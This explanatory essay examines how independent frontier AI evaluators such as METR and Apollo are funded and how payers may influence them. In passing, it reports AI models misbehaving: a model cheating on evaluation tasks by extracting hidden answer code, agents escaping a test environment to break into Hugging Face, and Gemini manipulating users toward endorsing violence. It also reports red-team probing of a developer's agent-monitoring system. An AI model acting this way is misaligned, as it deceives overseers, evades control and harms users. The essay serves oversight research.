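# Public and pooled funding for independent AI evaluators

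## What independent AI evaluators do and who can pay them

An independent AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI companies' models or checks their safety practices. Most of this work concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capabilities. Evaluators try to find out, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users. They need money for staff, computing power and specialist advice, and whoever provides it may gain some influence over them. Most of it now comes from philanthropy and AI companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Public money, or a fund that several companies pay into, could supplement both sources.

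Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people outside the developers work full time on testing the safety of frontier AI, including staff at government institutes. Developers still do most of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, and classed 68% of the evaluations as internal.

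The terms for this work overlap. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it, "verification" for confirming a specific claim, and "assessment" for work that includes either. They define an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance about a company's claims or its compliance with a standard.

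### One engagement, from access to report

A developer and an evaluator usually begin by negotiating a confidential contract that covers scope, access and publication. A June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) shows what happens next.

OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model, to a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited text in which it reasons before it answers. Evaluators ask for unguarded versions because they show what a model could do if someone got round its safeguards, as SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risks, explains in its published principles.

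METR then ran a set of software tasks to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, when it discarded the affected runs. METR considered none of these figures robust. This matters for funding because a payer who wanted a more favorable result could get one by influencing how the evaluator treats such data, without anyone falsifying a number.

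Besides running the tests, METR reviewed OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about its risk practices and incidents the company had logged in its own operations. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It published a report after OpenAI's communications and legal team had reviewed and approved the text.

Some evaluators now go further and work inside the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that give outsiders employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic, another large developer, uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, a second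 outside group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That would require a permanent team, which needs more predictable income than a three-week test does.

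### Independent evaluators and government evaluators

A government evaluator is a public body that tests AI models itself. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute, whose mission, according to its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is to equip governments with an empirical understanding of frontier AI safety. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

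Public money can finance this in-house work or go to evaluators outside government. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares the options for designing new tests. A government institute that builds its own tests can use classified information and is largely independent of the companies, but the work is expensive and does little to build expertise elsewhere. Grants to outside organisations encourage experimentation and let several teams replicate a result, but they give the public body less oversight. Thurnherr and colleagues would therefore keep tests that need classified weapons knowledge inside government and pay several outside groups to develop many of the others. They also note that public spending can fall, which leaves a country that relies only on its institute with a "single point of failure".

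An institution can both evaluate AI systems and fund other evaluators. The AI Security Institute runs its own tests and is also on METR's published list of funders.

A third kind of body, the independent verification organisation (IVO), is a private evaluator that a government licenses or designates to assess developers or their systems. The government does not necessarily fund the IVOs it licenses. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a version of the idea, developed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, in which developers must pay the government-licensed private regulators.

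### Four sources of income

An independent evaluator can receive fees from developers, gifts, payments from a pooled fund, or public money. In practice, these kinds of funding differ in who holds three powers.

| Source | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sets the amount | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fee | The developer under evaluation | Developer and evaluator, by negotiation | The developer, by not offering another contract |
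| Gift | The donor | The donor | The donor, by not renewing |
| Pooled fund | The body that runs the fund | The fund's rules for contributions, then its managers for each payment | The contributors if they pay voluntarily; lawmakers or a regulator if they must pay |
| Public money | A government body, by grant or contract | The legislature for the total, the government body for each award | The legislature, or the government body when an award ends |

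When the company under evaluation pays the evaluator a fee, it largely holds all three powers. This arrangement is known as the developer-pays model. Evaluators can limit the company's influence. SecureBio, for example, asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing in other engagements, and refuses any payment that depends on the results. These policies don't remove the hope of another contract. A legal duty to undergo an audit doesn't change who hires the auditor, either. Illinois' SB 315, in the passage that Charnock and colleagues quote, requires large developers themselves to "annually retain a third party".

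When gifts fund an evaluator, a donor holds the powers in the table's first row instead of the developer. The donor may have no stake in any particular result, but donors change their priorities, and Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" for a field of the size needed. Developers also often make gifts in kind by letting evaluators use their models for free. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls for the funded period, but credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

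A pooled fund holds money from several payers in a separate body that chooses and pays the evaluators, so no developer pays its own evaluator directly. How much this protects evaluators' independence depends on who governs the fund, since companies could collectively regain control through its board. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that one body decide which IVOs are qualified, and that a separately governed administrator collect the money and select, assign and pay the IVOs. Neither the companies nor the IVOs would help govern the administrator.

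Contributions to a pool may be voluntary or may come from a levy, a compulsory charge that a rule imposes on companies to finance oversight or evaluation. An authorisation is a law that creates a public programme or sets a spending ceiling for it. It does not provide the money, so an authorised programme can have nothing to spend. An appropriation is a law that permits a government body to spend public money for a stated purpose and period. Fee authority is legal permission for a public body to charge fees, but the body needs separate permission to keep and spend them.

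Brundage and colleagues also mention that evaluators could be paid by insurers, which have a financial interest in estimating risk accurately, or by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They recommend no single funding model, because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

### Independence in money, selection, access and publication

"Independent" can mean at least four things. An evaluator is independent in money if its income does not depend on the developer it assesses. It is independent in selection if someone other than that developer chooses the evaluator. It is independent in access if the developer cannot reward or punish it by granting or withholding access to models, records and staff. It is independent in publication if it decides what its report concludes and whether to publish it.

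METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was still subject to OpenAI's review. According to METR's note on the evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusion or takeaway as a result of the review. It also told readers not to interpret the exercise as robust formal oversight. SecureBio, by contrast, takes money from some developers but gives none of them authority to redact a result because it is unfavourable.

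Changing who pays evaluators largely leaves the problem of access unsolved. Developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator that wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, whoever funds it. An evaluator can avoid this by testing a model after release without the company's involvement, as METR did with two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025, but it then lacks the internal records that a partnership can provide. Contract terms address the problem more directly. Charnock and colleagues recommend access rights agreed in advance and a narrow right to redact sensitive information. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could negotiate access on evaluators' behalf, which would also make evaluators less financially dependent on company contracts.

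Funding also matters to independence because evaluators need to keep operating over time. Adan and colleagues treat freedom to judge and publish as only one condition of independent evaluation. The evaluator must also be able to run and repeat its tests, and have the institutional continuity to keep assessing. An organisation that can publish freely this year but may close next year lacks that continuity.

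### The case for outside money

The economic argument for paying evaluators from outside is that their published findings are what economists call a public good. Once an evaluator publishes a finding about a model's dangers, insurers, hospitals, governments and rival developers can all use it without reducing its use to others, and it is hard to charge them for it. Economists expect private buyers to purchase too little of such a good, because each buyer weighs the price only against its own benefit.

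Suppose an evaluation costs $1 million and would bring benefits worth $400,000 to the developer and $50,000 to each of forty outside organisations. The total benefit is $2.4 million, so the evaluation is well worth doing. But no single party gains enough to pay for it alone, and each outside organisation does best to wait for the others to pay.

The harms that evaluation might prevent spread in a similar way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a market failure in which a product's development cost does not reflect its total cost to society, and companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less cautious rival. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) borrows its public-goods framing from the economics of information security. *The Benchmark Ceiling*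 (2026) concludes that governments should fund the infrastructure of frontier evaluation as they fund other scientific measurement, and protect it by law from the interests of the companies being evaluated.

This argument is sound, but it supports less than its advocates sometimes want. Brundage and colleagues list several benefits to developers, including earlier discovery of costly faults, the trust of business customers and an advantage in bidding for contracts. Developers will therefore pay for some evaluation, but too little, and outside money needs to cover only part of the cost. The argument also leaves open who should provide that money. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that AI companies stand to gain most from advanced models and so could reasonably pay most of the cost, which fits a levy at least as well as general taxation. The argument also holds only for findings that reach the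 public. If a confidentiality agreement keeps the results with the developer, a government that pays for the evaluation has mostly bought the company a private service. Some secrecy is legitimate, as when SecureBio keeps certain test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but a public funder has good reason to insist on a right to publish conclusions.

On 27 March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, made an early official case for public support of independent AI evaluators in its recommendations on AI accountability. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), NTIA reported complaints that evaluators lacked qualified people, data, computing power and funding, and that auditors could become captured by the companies that hired them. It favoured more federal support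 for independent auditing and red-teaming (attacking a system to expose its weaknesses), including research funding, prizes, datasets, computing power and help in obtaining access. It also wanted the government to build its own evaluation capacity as a backstop to the private auditors.

NTIA saw that strict independence rules could shrink an already short supply of evaluators and raise the cost of hiring them, while looser rules could make audits less effective. Money alone would not solve this problem, and NTIA hoped that certification programmes would help. The agency could only make recommendations, since Congress would have to create a programme in law and fund it.

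## What AI evaluators live on now

Donors have paid for most of METR's growth since NTIA made those recommendations. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. Its first large backer was the Audacious Project, a funding initiative hosted by the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with METR and the research organisation RAND on tests for dangerous AI capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR's work.

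In August 2026 METR announced roughly $71 million in commitments over six months. It intends to spend the money on risk assessments, incidents, monitoring systems and research into what AI agents can do without human direction, Business Standard reports. Donors may pay a commitment over several years, so the figure is not directly comparable with one year's contributions. It is still large for an organization with around 35 staff and a highest advertised salary of $503,000, both figures from Business Standard. If all 35 people earned that much, the commitments would cover about four years of their pay, at $17.6 million a year.

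METR offers such salaries because AI companies want to hire the same people. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that her difficulty was finding talent rather than money. However, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a fundraising post, says that fundraising did limit recruitment to some degree because the companies' pay was rising so fast. The two statements are compatible, since more money helps METR compete for the few qualified researchers but doesn't quickly produce more of them. A public grant that capped salaries far below the AI companies' offers might therefore help METR less than its size suggests.

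### Where METR draws the line on company money

METR is funded mainly by donations, but it already receives some public money from the UK and the EU. Its named donors include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations, pooled philanthropic funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

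METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* says the organization also cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Gifts through its usual donation platform arrive in unrestricted batches, so those donors cannot tie their money to a particular project.

The companies do give METR free tokens, the units in which developers measure and bill the use of their models. METR uses them for evaluations, research and engineering, and calls the amount "significant" but does not give its value. Its cash income therefore does not include all the support it receives from developers. An evaluator that had to buy the same usage at the public price would need a larger budget.

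Some of METR's donors have also had a financial interest in one of the companies it assesses. When Anthropic announced a $124 million funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as a participant. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR donations, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, another METR donor. METR's rule for prospective donors covers employees of frontier companies but does not mention investors in them, who could in principle care a good deal about its conclusions.

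METR's general policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. It also argues that a wide range of donors protects its independence, which is plausible as long as it doesn't depend on any single donor. In her fundraising post, Barnes acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and her examples included donations from individuals. METR also has personal connections to AI developers. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, and she wants to hire people who might otherwise join a developer.

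None of this shows that a donor or a former colleague changed a finding. METR staff have reported faults at Anthropic, such as vulnerabilities in its monitoring system, which is some evidence against favouritism. But an outsider can't tell from a few critical findings whether METR softened or omitted others.

### Grants, subsidies and fees at other evaluators

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI and runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant for general support in October 2026 from Coefficient, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Coefficient had already given Epoch about $3.3 million that year for computing and a data centre tracker, and $8.5 million in April 2025. General support lets Epoch choose its own projects, but few other donors could replace a grant that large,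 so Coefficient's decision on renewal matters far more to Epoch than any small donor's. Epoch also reports work for xAI, Anthropic and the UK government.

Philanthropy sometimes pays for evaluations that a government needs. Founders Pledge, which directs donors' money to charities, describes a $500,000 grant to the research nonprofit FAR.AI for tests of manipulation by AI models. FAR.AI is developing the tests for a consortium that works for the European AI Office. Another $200,000 went to Apart Research for a six-month task force that runs similar evaluations for the same office. Founders Pledge wanted the results ready before the office's new enforcement powers took effect in August.

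In these cases the public body gets evidence it may not have had the budget or time to buy. The arrangement is fast, but private donors decide which of a regulator's needs to meet. It may also have changed a developer's conduct. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini model would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, though it refused the same request when asked directly. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge gave this account while arguing for a grant, so it had a reason to stress the success.

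Developers are a potential source of income for many other evaluators. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, either by paying them directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some assessors decline, but OpenAI doesn't name them, so the policy doesn't show whether a particular organisation, such as Apollo Research or Transluce, took money for a particular test.

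OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. The excerpts are more informative about publication than about money. The evaluator, called the "Supplier", may use its work in non-commercial research and academic publications. To do so, it must get permission before disclosing any of OpenAI's confidential information, and it must submit the text for OpenAI's written approval.

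The definition of confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and anything the supplier discovered by using that model. An evaluator that tests a model before release can therefore speak more freely once the model is public, though it still needs approval. If OpenAI keeps the model for internal use, the restriction lasts longer. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

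Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so an evaluator under that clause could not publish its own fee unless OpenAI allowed it. Better accounts from the evaluators would not fix this, because a reader would still need OpenAI's cooperation to find out how much of an evaluator's income depends on OpenAI.

### The embedded evaluations of autumn 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" as well. The agreements that followed made evaluators more dependent on developers for access, even when the evaluators took no fee.

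Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR staff access to hardware, office space and internal systems, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Anthropic told employees to share information with METR, except in categories it feared might leak, such as model architectures. Anthropic and METR made the agreement directly, without a third party assigning the evaluator. METR refuses company money, so its donors presumably pay its staff while Anthropic provides the workplace and equipment. The story does not give the terms for publication. Anthropic also arranged an embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting company that normally earns its money from client fees.

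OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It chose all four, and in many cases it can also approve individual members of their teams, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi gives the fullest account of the terms and quotes the announcements at length.

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | Who pays | What it may publish |
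|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers | No fee reported; OpenAI provides tools and computing power | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for redactions of confidential information |
| METR | An assessment of misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second, on monitoring, still under negotiation | METR's donors, under its rule against company money | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
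| Transluce | Six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No fee reported; OpenAI provides tools and computing power | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analysis of the inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | No fee reported | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

Press accounts of the four agreements report no payment terms. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) describes Apollo as a contractor of OpenAI but gives no payment amount. Evaluators that accept company money probably receive fees, but this is only inferred from OpenAI's standing offer of compensation.

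Goodfire has a commercial interest that the others may not share. The company has its own software platform for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. The primary audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. For Goodfire's owners, a sale to OpenAI could be worth far more than any assessment fee, so a rule that covered only fees would not cover the larger interest.

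OpenAI presented the programme partly as a way to meet its obligations under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". The accord has no legal force, and OpenAI could pick its own assessors and negotiate a different scope with each. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what many readers would expect an auditor to do.

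#### What the assessors may see and say

Apollo's terms for publication are better than the ones in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess. Readers could still be given a conclusion whose evidence they can't inspect, but they would know that something was missing.

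The rule for conversations with staff is stricter, and Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to warn the assessors would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge.

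In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

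In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, ideally with access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than this proposal. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, but only within the one training run that OpenAI chose. It can sample saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and testing, and the records of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

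Evaluators were short of time and staff even before these agreements. OpenAI at first invited the Hugging Face investigators for only two days on site, though they eventually spent six there. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. More money could pay for more reviewers, but any extra time on site would still depend on OpenAI.

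The argument over access became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised and had reduced the whole evaluation to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and were in contact with staff. He added that Apollo could request more. Nightingale expected Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Infobae reports that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly how far the access extends.

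This dispute is some evidence against the simplest fear about dependence, that an evaluator under contract will keep quiet. Apollo openly criticised OpenAI with months of the engagement still to run. It could do so partly because OpenAI had made a public promise that Apollo could hold it to. An evaluator with a routine confidential contract has no such promise to cite, and outsiders would be less likely to hear its complaints.

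OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, may also affect what evaluators learn. OpenAI said they had violated policies on sensitive information, and denied that it had punished them for raising concerns. The three dispute its account. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him that he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. As thezvi suggests, other employees may now be more cautious with outside assessors, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

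The published terms set out who holds power over the work, but outsiders would need other evidence to show that a developer had used that power to alter a conclusion. Hindustan Times reports that METR said OpenAI redacted some findings from an earlier pilot. Those redactions could have protected legitimate secrets or hidden embarrassing findings, and someone outside the company would have to compare the original report with the published one to tell which.

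### Two voluntary pools

Developers have also paid into two funds that support work by outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced the AI Safety Fund in October of that year. The fund received more than $10 million from the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt and Tallinn. It has paid for research on biological and cyber risks and on the safety of AI agents, including new methods of evaluation.

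At first the Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, administered the fund with help from an advisory committee that included experts from AI companies. Meridian closed in 2025, and the Forum, the developers' own association, took over managing the grants. The contributors stayed the same. A pool can lose some of its distance from the companies in this way even if no company tries to influence a grant.

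The AI Safety Fund is also small. Its initial $10 million would not cover one year of METR's payroll if every employee earned METR's top advertised salary. Its grants pay for specific research projects rather than an evaluator's permanent staff. Some proposals for a pooled fund would therefore enlarge the AI Safety Fund.

The AI Security Institute runs the second pool, the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million. The first backers included other public bodies in the UK and Canada, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total rose to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. This money is for grants and is separate from what the institute spends on its own tests.

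The Alignment Project mostly funds research on how to make AI systems act as people intend, and spends much less on evaluating particular companies' models. Developers therefore risk little by contributing, because the recipients are unlikely to publish a damaging assessment of their latest products. They might be less willing to contribute if such assessments were likely. Still, the Project is a working example of several developers voluntarily funding grants run by a government body, though any of them can decline to pay for another round.

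## How a payer can influence an evaluator

A developer that can decline to renew an evaluator's contract has some influence over the evaluator, even if it never threatens to do so. Economists worked out why by studying financial auditors. Auditors check a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company hires, pays and can fire them, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out.

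The standard account comes from the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo, beginning with *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (1981). Simunic and Stein summarise her argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986). An auditor's first year with a client costs more than later years because the auditor has to learn the business. Auditors competing for a new client therefore bid less than the first year costs them ("low balling") and make up the loss from later fees. If the client leaves early, the auditor never recovers that loss, so the threat of leaving gives the client bargaining power.

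But the auditor has other clients. If it approves false accounts to please one company and outsiders find out, the others may leave. DeAngelo compared the profits from those other clients to a bond that the auditor forfeits if it is caught. She concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones, because they have more to forfeit.

A simple inequality captures the choice. Suppose an evaluator has found a serious fault and cares only about money. It does better to report the fault candidly if

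pR < qL

Here p is how much a candid report raises the chance of losing the client, R is the future profit at stake, q is the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and L is the evaluator's loss if that happens. R is profit rather than revenue because an evaluator that loses a client no longer has the expense of doing that client's work. For a nonprofit, R can stand for income that supports staff it couldn't quickly move to another project.

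Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. The assumption that one exists is probably safer for evaluators who work inside an AI company, since they must learn its internal systems before they can test much. But the inequality requires only some future profit, from any source.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator expects to earn $2 million a year in profit from a developer for five years, so the future profit at stake, R, is $10 million if we ignore interest. Suppose also that a critical report has a 40% chance of losing the contract, while a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the evaluator $20 million. The expected cost is then $4 million for a critical report and $1 million for a lenient one, so the evaluator has a financial reason to be lenient even though exposure would cost it twice as much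 as losing the client.

This would reverse only if p fell below 10%, q rose above 20%, or L exceeded $80 million. A fund that assigns the evaluator lowers p. If the developer has no say in who gets the next assignment, p falls to zero and the evaluator loses no money by being candid.

That changes if one large contributor can shrink the fund. Suppose the evaluator earns the same $10 million from the fund, and a developer that supplies half the fund's money is 40% likely to withdraw after a critical report. Withdrawal would halve the evaluator's profit.

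| Arrangement | Expected cost of candour | Expected cost of leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | 40% of $10 million = $4 million | $1 million |
| Fund assigns, and no contributor can leave | $0 | $1 million |
| Fund assigns, but a developer supplying half the money can leave | 40% of $5 million = $2 million | $1 million |
| Fund assigns, but a developer supplying a tenth of the money can leave | 40% of $1 million = $400,000 | $1 million |

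A voluntary fund protects evaluators' candour better when no contributor supplies a large share of the money. The fund's managers have more at stake than any one evaluator, since a withdrawal would reduce the budget for all of them. To avoid one, they could assign a sensitive case to a more lenient evaluator without anyone having to alter a report.

### Influence over what the evaluator finds

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. A developer paying for an evaluation can lower the chance of discovery without making the evaluator less honest. If an evaluator has an 80% chance of finding a fault and a 90% chance of reporting what it finds, readers will learn of the fault 72% of the time. If the developer halves the evaluator's time on site and the chance of discovery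 falls to 40%, readers will learn of it only 36% of the time.

An evaluator can also decide not to look hard for problems it doesn't want to report, as Arruñada (2000) notes of auditors in *Audit Quality*. This leniency is especially hard to expose because every sentence in the report can be true. Simunic and Stein thought DeAngelo's account was vague on this point, since it did much better at explaining why a large auditor would report a breach than why it would find one.

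### Shopping for an evaluator

A developer that chooses its evaluator can get a favourable report without changing how any evaluator behaves. Suppose five honest evaluators differ in how much evidence they need before they call a model dangerous, and only one would pass a particular model. If the developer hires that one, the public sees an honest, favourable report. The other four never examine the model, so they have no basis for disputing the report.

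Payer influence can also change which evaluators survive over time. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical licensing scheme in which a developer needs an evaluation from any accredited organisation before it can release a model. Every accredited evaluator can give the same permission, so the least demanding ones attract the most customers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect evaluators to spend less on their methods as they report fewer problems, and to publicise minor risks to look rigorous. Licensing independent verification organisations would set a minimum standard, but developers could still shop among those that meet it.

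*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent for this kind of influence. The evidence from auditing is more mixed. Arruñada cites research by Krishnan in which companies were more likely to change auditors after their auditor had applied conservative standards and qualified its approval of the accounts. But later work by Krishnan and Stephens, which he also cites, suggests that the new auditor usually saw the same problems and reached a similar opinion, so companies may seek a more favorable opinion more often than they get one.

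Only a few organisations can do the most demanding AI tests, which limits the choice of evaluator. But a company that negotiates the scope of each assessment, as OpenAI did in autumn 2026, can still steer a strict evaluator towards a topic on which the company expects to do well.

### Bias that the evaluator doesn't notice

The inequality describes an evaluator that consciously weighs a contract against its reputation. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues doubt that most professionals do this. They argue that pressure to slant a conclusion builds gradually and that most people under it remain convinced that they are objective. They call this process "moral seduction".

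Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five hypothetical accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half read that an outside investor had. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those hired by the investor. The difference is modest, though chance would produce one that large only about 4% of the time. It appeared even though no real fee was at stake and the auditors had reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after the collapse of its client Enron, and the title of their consent form mentioned bias.

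The experiment also tested a possible remedy by having some auditors work out the right accounting themselves before they judged the company's version, but this made no significant difference. AI evaluators may have other good reasons to run their own tests before reading the developer's conclusions, but this experiment provides no evidence that doing so would remove the bias.

In a second experiment, 112 people recruited through newspapers and campus flyers played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. The agents had a reason to favour their own side in public. They then gave private valuations, which were still biased even though they could earn $3 by coming close to the figure set by a panel of experts. A larger reward might have reduced the bias, but the result suggests that people can't simply put a partisan role aside when asked.

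*Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* reports a related test in which 80 experienced auditors were reluctant to warn investors about a struggling client because they feared pushing it into bankruptcy. The study classes this reluctance as unintentional, but a hypothetical scenario can't easily rule out a deliberate choice. The auditors also feared harming the client, rather than losing a fee. An AI evaluator might similarly worry that a harsh report would discourage companies from letting outsiders in.

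If much of the bias is unconscious, heavier penalties for lenient reports will do less than the inequality predicts, because people don't expect to be punished for a report they believe. Changing who hires the evaluator is more promising because it removes one source of the bias, though it doesn't remove personal ties. Moore and his co-authors cite earlier evidence that affiliation can bias judgement even when no money is involved. This is a concern with evaluators who spend months alongside a developer's staff or used to work there.

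### Whether reputation is enough

One could object that an evaluator would be foolish to risk its credibility, its main asset, for a single client. Arruñada makes the best case for this view. He argues that markets punish a dishonest auditor faster and more flexibly than courts do, because clients can act on evidence that would not satisfy a judge. He also warns that under strict legal rules, auditors who fear lawsuits may report only what they can prove and leave out informed judgements that would help readers. AI evaluators could do the same, since much of what they learn about a company's safety practices is hard to document.

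Some statistical evidence supports the objection. In *Are large auditors more accurate than small auditors?*, Lennox found that large auditors' reports were more accurate and gave better signals of financial distress, after controlling for differences between their clients. This fits DeAngelo's theory, but investors may also be more willing to sue a large firm because it has more money to pay damages. The finding therefore doesn't show that reputation would be enough without the courts.

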